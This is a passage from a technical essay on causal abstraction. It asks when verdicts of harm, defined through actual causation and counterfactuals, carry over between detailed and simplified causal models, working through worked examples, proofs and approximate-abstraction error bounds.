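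Sometimes a sensible summary fails because some interventions on the coarse model match no intervention on the detailed one. Suppose each pixel in a 100 by 100 grid is black or white, and a coarse model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two numbers can differ by at most 2,500. No intervention on the pixels sets the first number while leaving the second free to take any value from 0 to 5,000, so the pair of variables gives a τ-abstraction but not a strong one. Beckers and Halpern point out that a single variable counting the black pixels in both halves together would give a strong abstraction.

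A different failure occurs with an object in the earth's gravitational field. The fine model has variables for the object's velocity v, height h and mass m. The coarse model has variables for its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. With the mass set to 2, varying the velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, so by the procedure above, the coarse counterpart of setting the mass to 2 is to do nothing. But if the object's velocity, height and mass are all 1, its energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and setting the mass to 2 doubles both. The coarse model would have to give both pairs of energies as the result of doing nothing in the same context.

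The coarse description is accurate, but it can't represent a change of mass, because mass contributes to both kinetic and potential energy. Beckers and Halpern make the example a τ-abstraction by allowing only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

Constructive abstraction is the last and strictest of Beckers and Halpern's conditions. It is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate cluster of fine variables, and τ ignores any fine variables outside these clusters. The election qualifies, since each voter belongs to only one group. The energies do not, because the mass would have to be in two clusters, and the halves of the grid do not, because they overlap. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the notion people need most often. They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive,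 perhaps with some minor technical conditions. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) prove a related equivalence under different definitions but say that it does not settle the conjecture.

With clusters, one can also say exactly what kinds of simplification are available. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, who want to know when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a neural network, show that any map built from clusters breaks down into three steps:

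1. Drop the variables that belong to no cluster.
2. Merge each remaining cluster into one variable, whose values are the combinations of the old values.
3. Merge values of the new variables.

The election example has no variables to drop. The 33 votes in a group become one variable with 2³³ values, and merging the combinations that have the same number of votes in favour leaves 34 values, from 0 to 33. Merging votes into a list loses no information, but merging values can erase a distinction that some effect depends on, as the voter with two votes showed. Dropping a variable makes it impossible to intervene on it.

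### Conservative extension

Halpern's 2014 paper on the stability of causation, the source of the five-variable model of Suzy and Billy, uses another notion of agreement between models, which starts from the smaller model. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it meets two conditions. First, M′ has the same exogenous variables as M and all of M's endogenous variables, with the same ranges, and it may have more endogenous variables. Second, for every endogenous variable X of M, if one sets all of M's other endogenous variables to any given values, X takes the same value in M′ as in M, in every context.

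Although this condition covers only interventions that set all but one of the old variables, it guarantees that M and M′ give the old variables the same values under every intervention on old variables. Suppose we intervene on some old variables in M′ and solve the model. For any old variable X that we did not set, also setting the other old variables to their values in this solution does not change X. By the definition, X therefore has the value that its equation in M gives for those values of the other variables. Since this is true of every such X, the values of the old variables also solve M under the same intervention, and an acyclic model has only one solution.

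The three-variable model of Suzy and Billy has variables for their throws (ST and BT) and for whether the bottle shatters (BS), with the equation BS = ST ∨ BT. The five-variable model adds SH and BH, which represent whether each rock hits the intact bottle. It is a conservative extension of the three-variable model because the bottle still shatters exactly when at least one child throws. One of the two models of Batman's death is likewise a conservative extension of the other.

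An extension can only add variables, whereas the fine model of an abstraction can split a value into several finer ones or replace a group total with 33 separate votes. An extension also keeps the same contexts, while τ_U may send many fine contexts to one coarse context. It seems natural to treat a conservative extension as a special case of abstraction in which τ deletes the new variables, but whether it counts as one depends on a detail in the definition of ω.

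### Interventions on the parts the coarse model leaves out

The intervention that decided the verdict on Suzy stops her from throwing and holds fixed that Billy's rock does not hit. In the five-variable model, the bottle then survives. Beckers and Halpern's procedure finds the coarse counterpart of this intervention by taking all the fine states with ST = 0 and BH = 0 and deleting SH and BH. This leaves every coarse state with ST = 0, so the counterpart is ST←0. But under ST←0 in the three-variable model, Billy still throws and the bottle shatters. Because the outcomes differ, the three-variable model is not a strong abstraction of the five-variable model, and hence not a constructive one either.

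Beckers and Halpern probably did not intend this. Their definition of constructive abstraction explicitly provides for fine variables that the coarse model drops, and they count Rubenstein and colleagues' example of dropping variables among the constructive abstractions. Their example of averaging runs into the same difficulty. It has n real-valued causes X_j and m effects, with

Y_i = a_i1 X_1 + … + a_in X_n + V_i,

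where V_i is exogenous and the coefficients of each cause add up to the same number a across all the effects. Adding up the effects and dividing by m shows that the average effect equals an/m times the average cause, plus the average of the V_i. A coarse model with only the two averages therefore predicts correctly what happens when one sets all the causes. Now set X_1 alone. If there are at least two causes, the others can still bring the average to any real number, so the procedure makes the counterpart "do nothing", although setting X_1 usually changes the average. Beckers and Halpern call this example a constructive abstraction, but by the letter of their definition it is not even a strong one.

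Geiger and colleagues restrict τ to maps built from clusters, which excludes the energy example. They also let some combinations of fine values have no coarse counterpart, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a coarse value for every combination. But they obtain ω in the same way, so the difficulties with dropped variables and averages remain.

Lorenz and Tull state the requirement in a way that avoids them. For a constructive abstraction, they consider only fine interventions that set whole clusters. If S is a set of coarse variables, setting all the fine variables in their clusters corresponds to setting S to the values that τ assigns. Interventions on part of a cluster, or on a variable outside every cluster, have no counterpart, so the coarse model does not have to match their results. The averages now meet the requirement, and so does the three-variable model of Suzy and Billy. More generally,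 if one model is a conservative extension of another, the smaller model is a constructive abstraction of the larger one, because the two agree under every intervention on the smaller model's variables. The change makes no difference for the election, because fixing only some of a group's votes always restricts the group's possible total and so never had a coarse counterpart.

The whole-cluster version is better for studying harm. On the stricter reading, a model that omitted how Suzy's throw led to the broken bottle would be unfaithful, so the question of why two faithful models disagree would not arise. But meeting the whole-cluster standard guarantees nothing about what happens when one freezes only part of a cluster, and a verdict of actual causation can depend on freezing a variable, such as BH, that the coarse model omits.

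### Counterfactuals and mechanisms

The requirement so far has been that two models agree in every context. When the context is uncertain, one can instead require them to agree about the probabilities of counterfactuals. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) define abstraction by requiring τ to map the fine model's joint distribution over what would happen under each of several interventions to the coarse model's. Such a distribution includes, for example, the probability that a patient would recover both with a treatment and without it. The two models of the treatment and the coin disagree about this probability, so neither is an abstraction of the other in this sense.

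Their definition also covers Rubin causal models, which list each individual's outcome under various interventions without equations. A common simplification replaces the doses of aspirin a person might take, from 300 to 600 mg, with the single value "took aspirin". This works if, for each person, every dose would lead to the same outcome. Statisticians often make this assumption when they say that a treatment has no hidden versions with different effects.

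Merging doses that have different effects can produce a strange coarse description. Suppose someone took 300 mg of aspirin and felt fine but would have felt sick after 600 mg. If the detailed list includes what actually happened and the outcome of setting the dose to 600 mg, then in the coarse description the person took aspirin and felt fine, but would have felt sick if they had taken aspirin. No causal model with equations can produce this result, since setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If the list also includes the fact that setting the dose to 300 mg leaves the person feeling fine, no coarse description is consistent, because "took aspirin" would have to lead to both outcomes. Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin causal model is a coarsening of one that a causal model with equations can represent. A counterfactual that looks impossible may therefore be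 a sign that someone has merged things that behave differently.

Requiring agreement on every counterfactual would be too strict in many applications. In their work on neural causal abstractions, Xia and Bareinboim require agreement only on a chosen set of counterfactual questions, an approach that Lorenz and Tull restate in their own framework. Geiger and colleagues measure how closely two models agree when the match is not exact. Another variant, interchange abstraction, tests only interventions that set variables to values the fine model produces for some input. This is easier to check on a neural network than a requirement covering every possible setting of its parts.

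Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each coarse equation must match its own block of fine equations. A constructive abstraction needs the two models to reach matching states, but does not need this match between equations. Lorenz and Tull prove that, in a deterministic model, a constructive abstraction is also a mechanism-level one exactly when its clusters meet a condition on the causal structure. The condition is that, for each coarse variable, tracing the causal arrows backwards from the fine variables in its cluster, and stopping at the clusters of its coarse parents, never leads to the cluster of any other coarse variable.

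The election passes this test, because tracing back from the votes in a group leads only to the two ads and to exogenous variables. But if the second ad always persuaded one person in the first group and put off another, it would change who votes in favour but never how many. A coarse model with no arrow from that ad to G1 would still give the right totals under every intervention on whole clusters. The fine model, though, would have arrows from the ad to two of the group's votes, so no block of fine equations would match the coarse equation for G1 without including the ad. This mismatch would not by itself change a verdict of harm, because both definitions of harm depend only on the states a model reaches under interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions of interest in practice pass the test.

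## When a verdict of harm carries over from one level to the other

A coarse model that meets the whole-cluster standard agrees with the fine model about every intervention on whole clusters. Some verdicts of harm depend only on these interventions, so they must be the same in both models, but others depend on interventions that the coarse model cannot express. Nobody seems to have published a theorem that separates the two kinds. Beckers and Halpern leave to future work the related question of whether it makes sense to call an event in a fine model an actual cause of an event in a coarse one. The results below are therefore derived from the published definitions of harm and abstraction, with full proofs.

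### Three conditions

The results concern a fine model, a coarse model and a map τ built from clusters. Each model has a single outcome variable, and the fine model's outcome is the only variable in its cluster. The results require three conditions.

1. Interventions: the coarse model meets the whole-cluster standard, so in every fine context both routes to a coarse state agree whenever one sets whole clusters.
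2. Utility: the utility of a fine outcome depends only on the coarse outcome that τ assigns to it, and both models use the same default.
3. Contrasts: every fine alternative to the action has a coarse counterpart, and every coarse alternative is the counterpart of at least one fine alternative.

Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, although their examples need only one number. If it does vary, the default in each fine context has to equal the default in the matching coarse context.

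Suppose a care home gives a resident a drug every morning and evening of one day, at a dose of 0, 25 or 50 mg each time. A blood test the next day measures a marker, and the hospital admits anyone whose marker is 6 or higher. The fine model has variables for the two doses and the marker. The coarse model has variables only for whether the resident was treated (given any of the drug) and whether she went to hospital. Staying at home has utility 1, going to hospital has utility 0.2, and the default utility is 1.

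This resident reacts badly to any amount of the drug. Her marker is 4.6 on days she takes none. On other days it is 6 plus 0.01 for each milligram she takes.

| Morning dose | Evening dose | Marker | Coarse description | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0 mg | 4.6 | untreated, at home | 1 |
| 25 mg | 0 mg | 6.25 | treated, in hospital | 0.2 |
| 50 mg | 0 mg | 6.5 | treated, in hospital | 0.2 |
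| 50 mg | 50 mg | 7.0 | treated, in hospital | 0.2 |

Other residents tolerate the drug, and their markers stay below 6 at every dose. The three conditions hold for both kinds of resident. When Ibeling and Icard merged several doses of aspirin into one value, they needed every dose to have the same outcome. Here the doses affect the marker differently, but the coarse model also merges the marker's values, so the doses only need to leave the resident on the same side of 6.

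### But-for harm carries over in both directions

The fine realisation of a coarse event is the set of actual values of all the fine variables in the corresponding cluster. If the resident had 50 mg in the morning and 50 mg in the evening, those two doses together are the fine realisation of her being treated. Under the three conditions, a coarse event is a but-for harm exactly when its fine realisation is, and the amount of harm is the same.

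The proof begins with the actual case, where there is no intervention. There, τ maps the fine outcome to the coarse outcome, so the two have the same utility. If some coarse alternative x′ would have led to a better outcome, then by the contrast condition there is a setting z′ of the fine cluster whose counterpart is x′. By the intervention condition, setting the cluster to z′ leads to a fine outcome that τ maps to the coarse outcome under x′. These two outcomes are equally good by the utility condition, so z′ would also have led to a better outcome than the actual one, and the fine realisation is a but-for harm as well.

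In the other direction, suppose that some setting z′ of the fine cluster would have led to a better outcome, and let x′ be its coarse counterpart. The coarse outcome under x′ is then just as good as the fine outcome under z′. x′ must differ from the coarse variable's actual value, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing and so could not have improved the outcome. The coarse event is therefore a but-for harm.

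The requirement that the actual utility be below the default is met in both models or in neither, because the actual utility and the default each have the same value in both models. The amounts of harm are equal because every improvement available in one model is available in the other.

If the resident had 50 mg both times, the coarse model has one alternative, no treatment, and the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.2 = 0.8. The fine model has eight alternative pairs of doses. Seven include some of the drug and still put her in hospital, and the eighth is no drug at all, which again gives a harm of 0.8.

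This result concerns the two doses together. Neither dose is a but-for cause on its own, because the other would have been enough to put her in hospital. The pair can still count as a but-for harm because the counterfactual account, as Beckers and colleagues formalise it, applies to sets of variables as well as to single ones. The account also has no minimality requirement like AC3, so a pair counts even if one of the doses made no difference.

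Under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, verdicts of harm also carry over in both directions, as long as the fine default action is a realisation of the coarse one. Their utility can depend on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, so the utility condition has to cover all three. The two models also give the same expected harm if the probability of each coarse context is the sum of the probabilities of the fine contexts that map to it. They can disagree when someone conditions on a detail that only the fine model includes, such as the exact marker. The coarse result is then an average of the fine results for the different values of that detail.

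### Harm based on actual causation carries down

Suppose that in the coarse model X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than a better outcome O = o′ when we hold a set W of coarse variables at their actual values. Let Z contain all the fine variables in the cluster of X, or in the clusters of each of its variables if X stands for several. We can check the three parts of the definition for Z in the fine model.

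- AC1 holds, because the fine realisation and the fine outcome both occurred.
- AC2 holds as well. Hold every fine variable in the clusters of W at its actual value, and set Z to some realisation of x′. This is an intervention on whole clusters, so τ maps the resulting outcome to o′. That fine outcome is as good as o′, and therefore better than what happened.
- AC3 can fail, because changing only some of the variables in Z might have been enough.

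If AC3 fails, there is a smallest part of Z that satisfies AC2 for the same two fine outcomes, because Z itself satisfies AC2 and has finitely many variables. This part is not empty, because changing nothing and holding some variables at their actual values produces the actual outcome. It satisfies all three requirements. So whenever a coarse event harms someone, either its fine realisation or some part of that realisation harms them too. The harm is at least as large, because the two fine outcomes have the same utilities as o and o′.

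Suppose the resident had 50 mg in the morning and nothing in the evening. Her being treated is then realised by a pair, a morning dose of 50 mg and an evening dose of 0. Setting only the morning dose to 0 would have kept her at home, so the pair fails AC3 and the morning dose alone harmed her. The evening dose of 0 is as irrelevant as the sneeze in Halpern's example of the dropped cigarette. If she had 50 mg both times, removing one dose would not have helped, so the pair passes AC3 and harmed her as a pair. The coarse verdict that the treatment harmed her is right in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the morning dose alone or the pair did the harm.

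### Why it need not carry up

Both models can also include the doctor's order for the morning dose. If the doctor gives the order, the resident gets 50 mg in the morning. If the resident gets nothing in the morning, the night nurse gives her 50 mg in the evening. In fact the doctor gave the order, and the resident went to hospital. The three conditions still hold. With or without the order, she gets 50 mg that day and has a marker of 6.5, so in the coarse model she is treated and goes to hospital either way.

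In the coarse model, the order did no harm. Removing it leaves her treated, and the only other variable we could hold fixed is the treatment itself, which also puts her in hospital. In the fine model, we can remove the order while holding the evening dose at its actual value of 0. She then gets none of the drug, her marker is 4.6 and she stays at home, so the order harmed her by 0.8.

This is a case of preemption in which the backup is inside a cluster. An evening dose of 0 does not determine whether the resident was treated, so holding the dose at 0 does not correspond to any setting of the coarse variable. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains an example with the same structure, in which an intervention sets only one of two clustered variables.

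Harm carries over from the fine model to the coarse one if the fine event and everything held fixed consist of whole clusters. The fine intervention then has a coarse counterpart that leads to an equally good outcome, so AC1 and AC2 hold in the coarse model. The coarse event harms the person, or some part of it does if it involves several variables. As long as the three conditions hold, merging values cannot by itself change a verdict about a single variable, because any set of fine variables consists of whole clusters when every cluster has one member and τ drops nothing. An example is a fine model that recorded only the day's total in milligrams. It would have no evening dose to hold fixed, and it would give the same verdict as the coarse model, that the order did no harm. The verdict in the original example therefore changes because the fine model has two dose variables, and measuring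 the dose in milligrams makes no difference.

Verdicts of strict harm are less robust, and may not even carry over from the coarse model to the fine one. Suppose the resident had 50 mg in the morning. If she had missed that dose, the night nurse would have made up for it with 200 mg, which would have made her much more ill. The coarse model distinguishes no drug, a normal dose and an overdose. In that model, having a normal dose rather than none strictly harmed her. In the fine model, AC3 again singles out the morning dose. Skipping that dose would have been better for her if we hold the evening dose at 0, but with nothing held fixed, skipping it would have led to the overdose. In this model, the morning dose therefore harmed her but did not strictly harm her.

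### Coarse models that are only roughly right

Few coarse models summarize a fine model exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to coarse models that make small errors. Their running example is the climate pattern El Niño. The fine model has variables for wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points across the equatorial Pacific, while the coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. The coarse model predicts the effects of wind on temperature well but not perfectly.

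They measure the error as follows:

1. Choose a distance between coarse states.
2. For each fine context and each allowed intervention, find the coarse state by both routes, through the fine model and through the coarse one, and measure the distance between the results.
3. Take the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat this for every surjective way of matching fine contexts to coarse ones, and keep the smallest result.

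The coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction if the answer is at most α, and an exact abstraction if the answer is zero.

The paper leaves the choice of distance open because the right choice depends on what the modeller cares about. A modeller with no interest in a variable can give it zero weight. For harm, the obvious distance is the difference in the person's utility. Different outcomes with the same utility are then at distance zero. The paper's formal definition of a distance rules this out, although giving a variable zero weight has the same effect. With this distance, an error of zero no longer guarantees an exact abstraction, but it does guarantee the same verdicts of but-for harm, as long as the models also agree about which action was taken.

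Suppose that 1 in 100 residents can tolerate 25 mg a day but no more, and that the coarse model treats them as reacting badly to the drug. On 25 mg, such a resident stays at home with utility 1, but the coarse model predicts that she is in hospital with utility 0.2, so the worst-case error is 0.8. Matching her to a different coarse context does not help, because "treated" has only one result in each coarse context, while 25 mg and 50 mg have different results for her.

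For models with probabilities, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also define measures that are less sensitive to rare cases. One can average the error over contexts and then take the worst intervention, here a total of 25 mg, which gives 0.8/100 = 0.008. One can also average over the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention, if one knows how likely each is. People who set a room to 70°F, for example, do not usually make one corner very hot and the rest very cold. If a tenth of treated residents get 25 mg, the error falls to 0.0008. One can also report how often the error reaches a chosen size.

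The error also depends on which model is approximated. If a coarse model is an exact abstraction and its predictions are then changed by at most α, the total error is at most α. If the fine model is approximated instead, τ can magnify the error. For example, a marker value of 5.99 instead of 6.00 is a tiny error in the fine model, but in the coarse model it is the difference between home and hospital.

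### How far off the amount of harm can be

Let a be the person's actual utility in the fine model and b the utility she would have had under some alternative. Let a* and b* be the corresponding utilities in the matched coarse context, and suppose that each is off by at most ε. Relative to this alternative, the harm in the fine model is

max(0, min(d, b) − a),

and the coarse model has the same formula with a* and b*. Capping two numbers at d cannot move them further apart, so min(d, b) and min(d, b*) differ by at most ε. Subtracting the actual utilities adds at most another ε, and replacing negative results with zero cannot widen the gap. The two amounts of harm therefore differ by at most 2ε. If this is true for every alternative, it is also true for the largest harm over all alternatives. The same argument covers Richens and colleagues' formula in a known context, with b as the utility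 under the default action.

No smaller bound holds in general. Let d = 1 and ε = 0.05. If the utilities are a = 0.20 and b = 0.80 in the fine model and a* = 0.25 and b* = 0.75 in the coarse one, the harms are 0.60 and 0.50, which differ by 0.10, or 2ε. If b and b* are both at or above the default, the cap removes any difference between them, and the harms differ by at most ε.

A yes-or-no verdict can still flip. Suppose the alternative and the default both have utility 1, and the coarse model rounds an actual utility of 0.98 up to 1. The fine model then gives a harm of 0.02 and the coarse model gives none. But this can happen only when the amount of harm is near zero. If the coarse amount is greater than 2ε, the fine model must also give some harm, and if the coarse amount is zero, the fine amount is at most 2ε. It would be sensible to treat the verdict as undecided when a coarse model gives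 a small positive amount.

All this assumes that nothing is held fixed. In the case of the doctor's order, the abstraction is exact, so ε is 0, but harm based on actual causation still differs by 0.8 between the two models. Even when only whole clusters are held fixed, their actual values must match across the two models. Otherwise the clusters are held at different values, and the comparison is between two different interventions.

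If the errors under the action and under a default action each average at most ε over matched contexts, then expected harm is off by at most 2ε. In the care home, with ε = 0.008, that allows an error of 0.016 in the expected harm of giving 25 mg rather than nothing. The actual error is 0.008, because the coarse model includes a harm of 0.8 that did not occur for 1 resident in 100. Taking the largest harm over k alternatives in each context raises the bound to (k + 1)ε, because the errors for different alternatives may fall on different people. Without matched contexts there is no bound. For example, the two models of the treatment and the coin have the same recovery rates but different expected harms.

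### Testing abstractions by sampling interventions

One can rarely check every intervention on a large system, so in practice one needs a score based on a sample. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty candidate scores on ten simulated systems with known, correct coarse models. The systems included a gas of interacting particles (summarised by the gas laws), a population of predators and prey, a gene network, several electronic circuits and the MOS 6502 processor. They also deliberately broke each abstraction by altering one of the models or the map between them. They wanted a score from 0 to 1 that was at most 0.10 for correct abstractions and at least 0.15 for broken ones.

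Scores that compared only outputs, statistical patterns or the information in each model were unreliable. Scores based on interventions did best, especially a new one called the causal abstraction error. This is the average difference between the results from the fine and coarse models across a sample of interventions. It also includes any effect on the result from disturbing fine variables that the coarse model leaves out.

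The researchers then planted six errors, each either invisible in ordinary data or detectable only under particular interventions. The table compares the new score with a version that leaves the omitted variables alone and with interchange intervention accuracy. The latter is an existing score for neural networks, computed by copying internal values from one run into another and checking only the outputs.

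| Planted error | Causal abstraction error | Same, leaving omitted variables alone | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable affects the outcome | found | missed | missed |
| Omitted variables can open a backup path | found | missed | missed |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong equation, and a later equation compensates | found | found | missed |
| The coarse model mistakes a side effect for a cause of the outcome | found | found | found |
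| The coarse model is wrong only in states that no input produces | found | found | found |
| The coarse model mistakes a cause of the outcome for a side effect | found | found | missed |

Several of these errors would affect verdicts of harm. In the side-effect test, the fine model has m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, while the coarse model has y = 1.5m + 0.5. Both models give the same y for every x, but in the fine model m has no effect on y. If y were someone's health, a harm could be wrongly attributed to m under the coarse model.

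In the backup-path test, the outcome in the broken version is m ∨ (a ⊕ b), where a ⊕ b is 1 when exactly one of the omitted variables a and b is 1. The backup path has no effect until someone disturbs a or b. Omitted variables of this kind are one reason harm based on actual causation may not carry up to the coarse model. If disturbing them never changes the coarse result, whatever else one sets, then holding them fixed cannot change it either, and they cannot create a disagreement about harm. Clusters can still create one. One version of the score, which samples coarse interventions and sets whole clusters to match, would give a perfect score to the coarse model of the doctor and the night nurse, although the harm done by the order does not appear in that model.

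The results also have limits as evidence about harm. Outside the planted tests, only the logic circuit and the gene network had any omitted variables to disturb. All the coarse models were deterministic, and Méloux and colleagues leave to future work counterfactual comparisons, which require noise in one model to match noise in the other. For the gas, whose simulator is itself random, they compared distributions of results, and a low score on that comparison does not give the ε in the bound above.

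About 30 sampled interventions were enough to expose most of the broken abstractions, although the gas needed more. Rarer errors take more samples to find. The researchers confirmed this using small neural networks built to rank the numbers in a sequence: the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the coarse model is wrong. In the care home, 1 resident in 100 tolerates 25 mg but no more, and a tenth of treated residents get that dose. A random test of the treatment would hit this error about once in 1,000 tries, so a sample of 30 would miss it about 97% of the time.

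## Adding intermediate steps to the model

In the care home example, merging two doses into one variable removed the verdict that the doctor's order did harm. Leaving out a step between an event and its outcome can also remove a verdict of harm, even if all the other variables stay the same.

### Two models of Batman's death

Let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack, C be 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D be 1 if he dies. The small model has the equation D = H ∨ C. The larger model adds S, for whether the heart attack kills him, and K, for whether the cannonball does:

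S = H
K = ¬S ∧ C
D = S ∨ K

In the actual context, H and C are both 1. Let being alive have utility 1, being dead have utility 0, and the default utility be 1.

| Intervention | D in the small model | S | K | D in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H←0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H←0, K←0 | not available | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the larger model allows the intervention in the last row, which holds K at its actual value. The heart attack therefore does a harm of 1 in the larger model and none in the smaller one.

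The larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one. Substituting the equations for S and K into the equation for D gives H ∨ (¬H ∧ C), which is equivalent to H ∨ C. H and C depend only on the context in both models. Setting H, C or D therefore has the same effects on these three variables in both models, so experiments on them alone could not distinguish the two.

If τ deletes S and K, and we allow only interventions on H, C and D, the small model passes every test up to τ-abstraction and also meets the whole-cluster standard. It fails strong abstraction as Beckers and Halpern define it, because it cannot represent holding K at 0. The three-variable model of Suzy and Billy fails for the same kind of reason.

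Requiring strong abstraction would rule out new harms of this kind. If a model remains a strong abstraction after we drop some variables, then freezing those variables never changes the others, so any single event that does harm in the larger model also does harm in the smaller one. But a model meets this requirement only if the dropped variables never affect the ones we keep, as with side effects that have no further consequences. An intermediate step does affect a later variable, so the requirement excludes every model that leaves one out, including the many in which no verdict of harm would change.

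### Unpacking an outcome

Beckers and colleagues' "Sophie's choice" case, in which someone must choose which of two children will live, works the same way. Let X be 1 or 2 depending on which child the person chooses, and let the outcome O record which children live. Let the chooser's utility be 1 if both live, 0.5 if only one lives (whichever it is) and 0 if neither does, and let the default be 1. She chooses the first child.

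In a model with only X and O, the choice does her no harm, because the only alternative is an equally bad outcome. The larger model adds L1 and L2, for whether each child lives. L1 is 1 if X = 1, L2 is 1 if X = 2, and O is the pair of them. This is again a conservative extension, since setting X leads to the same outcome as before. But if we now hold L1 at 1 and switch the choice, both children live, so the choice strictly harmed her, by 0.5. (The choice harms the second child in both models, because that child would have lived if she had chosen differently.)

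This verdict seems to conflict with the same paper's earlier rule against intervening on separate parts of an outcome. Holding the first child's survival fixed while letting the second child's change looks like such an intervention. One could reply that L1 and L2 are causes of the outcome and not parts of it, but here the outcome consists only of who lives.

The rule matters beyond this example, because without it almost any trade-off counts as a harm. The painful injection that prevents a fatal illness is one such trade-off. The patient's utility is 0.98 if she has the injection, 0 if she dies of the illness, and 1 if she has neither pain nor illness. If the model contains only the injection and the outcome, the injection does no harm. If we add separate variables for the pain and the protection, we can remove the injection while holding the protection fixed. The patient then has neither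 pain nor illness, so with a default of 1 the injection harmed her by 0.02. It did not strictly harm her, because without it she would have died. In Sophie's choice the two alternatives are equally good, so even requiring strict harm does not remove the verdict of harm.

### Verdicts that alternate without end

If adding one variable can change a verdict, adding another might change it back. In his 2014 paper on stability, Halpern proved that the verdict can keep switching forever as variables are added under the updated Halpern-Pearl definition, which preceded the modified one. The updated definition lets us set other variables to values they did not actually have, but it requires the effect to persist, with the cause in place, when any of the variables return to their actual values.

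His proof starts with two unrelated events, A and B, that both occur. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. With no other variables, A is not a cause of B.
2. Add a variable X1 that is actually 1, and let B fail to occur if A and X1 are both 0. We may set X1 to 0, and B then depends on A, so A becomes a cause.
3. Add Y1, which copies X1. B now fails to occur if A, X1 and Y1 are all 0, or if A is 1 and X1 and Y1 differ. We can still make B depend on A by setting X1 to 0. But if Y1 then returns to its actual value of 1, it differs from X1 and B does not occur, even with A in place. So A is no longer a cause.
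4. Add X2 and Y2 in the same way, then X3 and Y3, and so on.

Each model is a conservative extension of the one before, because a new variable makes a difference only when someone sets it to an unusual value. Halpern found the result "somewhat disconcerting" but did not think it was a real problem. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. It is reasonable for the child's causal judgements to change with that discovery. Halpern expects few further discoveries to matter, because most unnoticed features make a difference only in very abnormal circumstances.

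Harm rests on the modified definition, which gives different results for Halpern's sequence.

| Variable added | Is A a cause? (updated) | Is A a cause? (modified) | Is A part of a joint cause? (modified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| X1 | yes | no | yes, with X1 |
| Y1 | no | no | no |
| X2 | yes | no | yes, with X2 |
| Y2 | no | no | no |

All the new variables have the actual value 1, and holding them at 1 never makes B depend on A, so A is never a cause by itself under the modified definition. Once we add X1, changing A and X1 together prevents B, so they are a joint cause. After we add Y1, changing X1 alone prevents B if we hold Y1 at 1, so A is no longer part of the cause under the minimality condition AC3. Even under the modified definition, then, whether an event is *part* of a cause can alternate without end as we add variables.

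### A single event that harms goes on harming

For a single event, the modified definition permits only one change, from no harm to harm. Suppose that X = x harms someone in a model M, and that M′ is a conservative extension of M with the same utilities and default. Each part of the definition carries over:

- AC1 holds in M′, because all the old variables keep their actual values.
- AC2 holds with the same contrast and the same frozen variables. These are all old variables, and the two models agree about every intervention on old variables.
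- AC3 holds automatically for a single variable.
- The outcomes are the same as before, so their utilities still satisfy H1 and H2.

H3, the extra condition for strict harm, also carries over, because it concerns only what happens under X←x′ with nothing held fixed. The amount of harm can grow but never shrink, because every contrast available in M is still available in M′, and M′ may add new ones.

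This makes a verdict of harm difficult to dispute. In the example of the drowning soldier, the officer's inaction counts as a harm once the model has a variable for whether the first sharpshooter shoots. Adding detail about the riverbank, the rifles or the soldier's wounds cannot reverse that verdict if the relations among the existing variables stay the same. Anyone defending the officer has to argue that the variable should not be in the model, or that the default or the utilities are wrong.

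Richens and colleagues' basic definition of harm does not freeze any variables, so its verdicts do not change under a conservative extension. Adding intermediate steps in this way therefore cannot make it count Batman's heart attack as a harm.

### Joint causes can shrink

When two or more events jointly harm someone, AC1 and AC2 still hold in the larger model, but AC3 may fail. If it does, some subset of the events still counts as harming the person, but the other events may not.

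The forest fire shows how much can depend on which variables we add. Suppose the fire destroys someone's cabin. In the model with F = L ∨ ML, the lightning (L) and the arsonist's match (ML) jointly harm the owner. We can add variables for the different ways the forest might burn: P if lightning burns it without a match, Q if the match burns it without lightning, and R if both burn it together.

| Variables added | Equation for the fire | Lightning | Match |
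|---|---|---|---|
| none | F = L ∨ ML | part of a joint harm | part of a joint harm |
| Q | F = L ∨ Q | harms | cleared |
| P | F = ML ∨ P | cleared | harms |
| P, Q and R | F = P ∨ Q ∨ R | harms | harms |

In the second row, Q is actually 0 because there was lightning. If we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Removing the match makes no difference, and AC3 excludes it from any larger cause. The third row is the same with the lightning and the match swapped. In the last row, we can hold P and Q at 0 and remove either event to prevent the fire.

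The second and fourth rows come from Halpern, who regards these changes as a strength of the modified definition. In his view, including a variable for how the fire started indicates that we care how it started, and if we care only about whether lightning was responsible, we need only the variable Q. This is easier to accept for explanations than for harm, because whether the arsonist harmed the cabin's owner should not depend on which of the two causes interests the modeller.

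The fourth model is a conservative extension of the second, so the verdict on the match can change from harming jointly to not harming, and then to harming by itself. Adding more variables can overturn a verdict of not harming, but not a verdict of harming by itself. A lawyer for the arsonist could introduce Q, but the other side could respond by adding P and R, and after that no further variable would help the defence.

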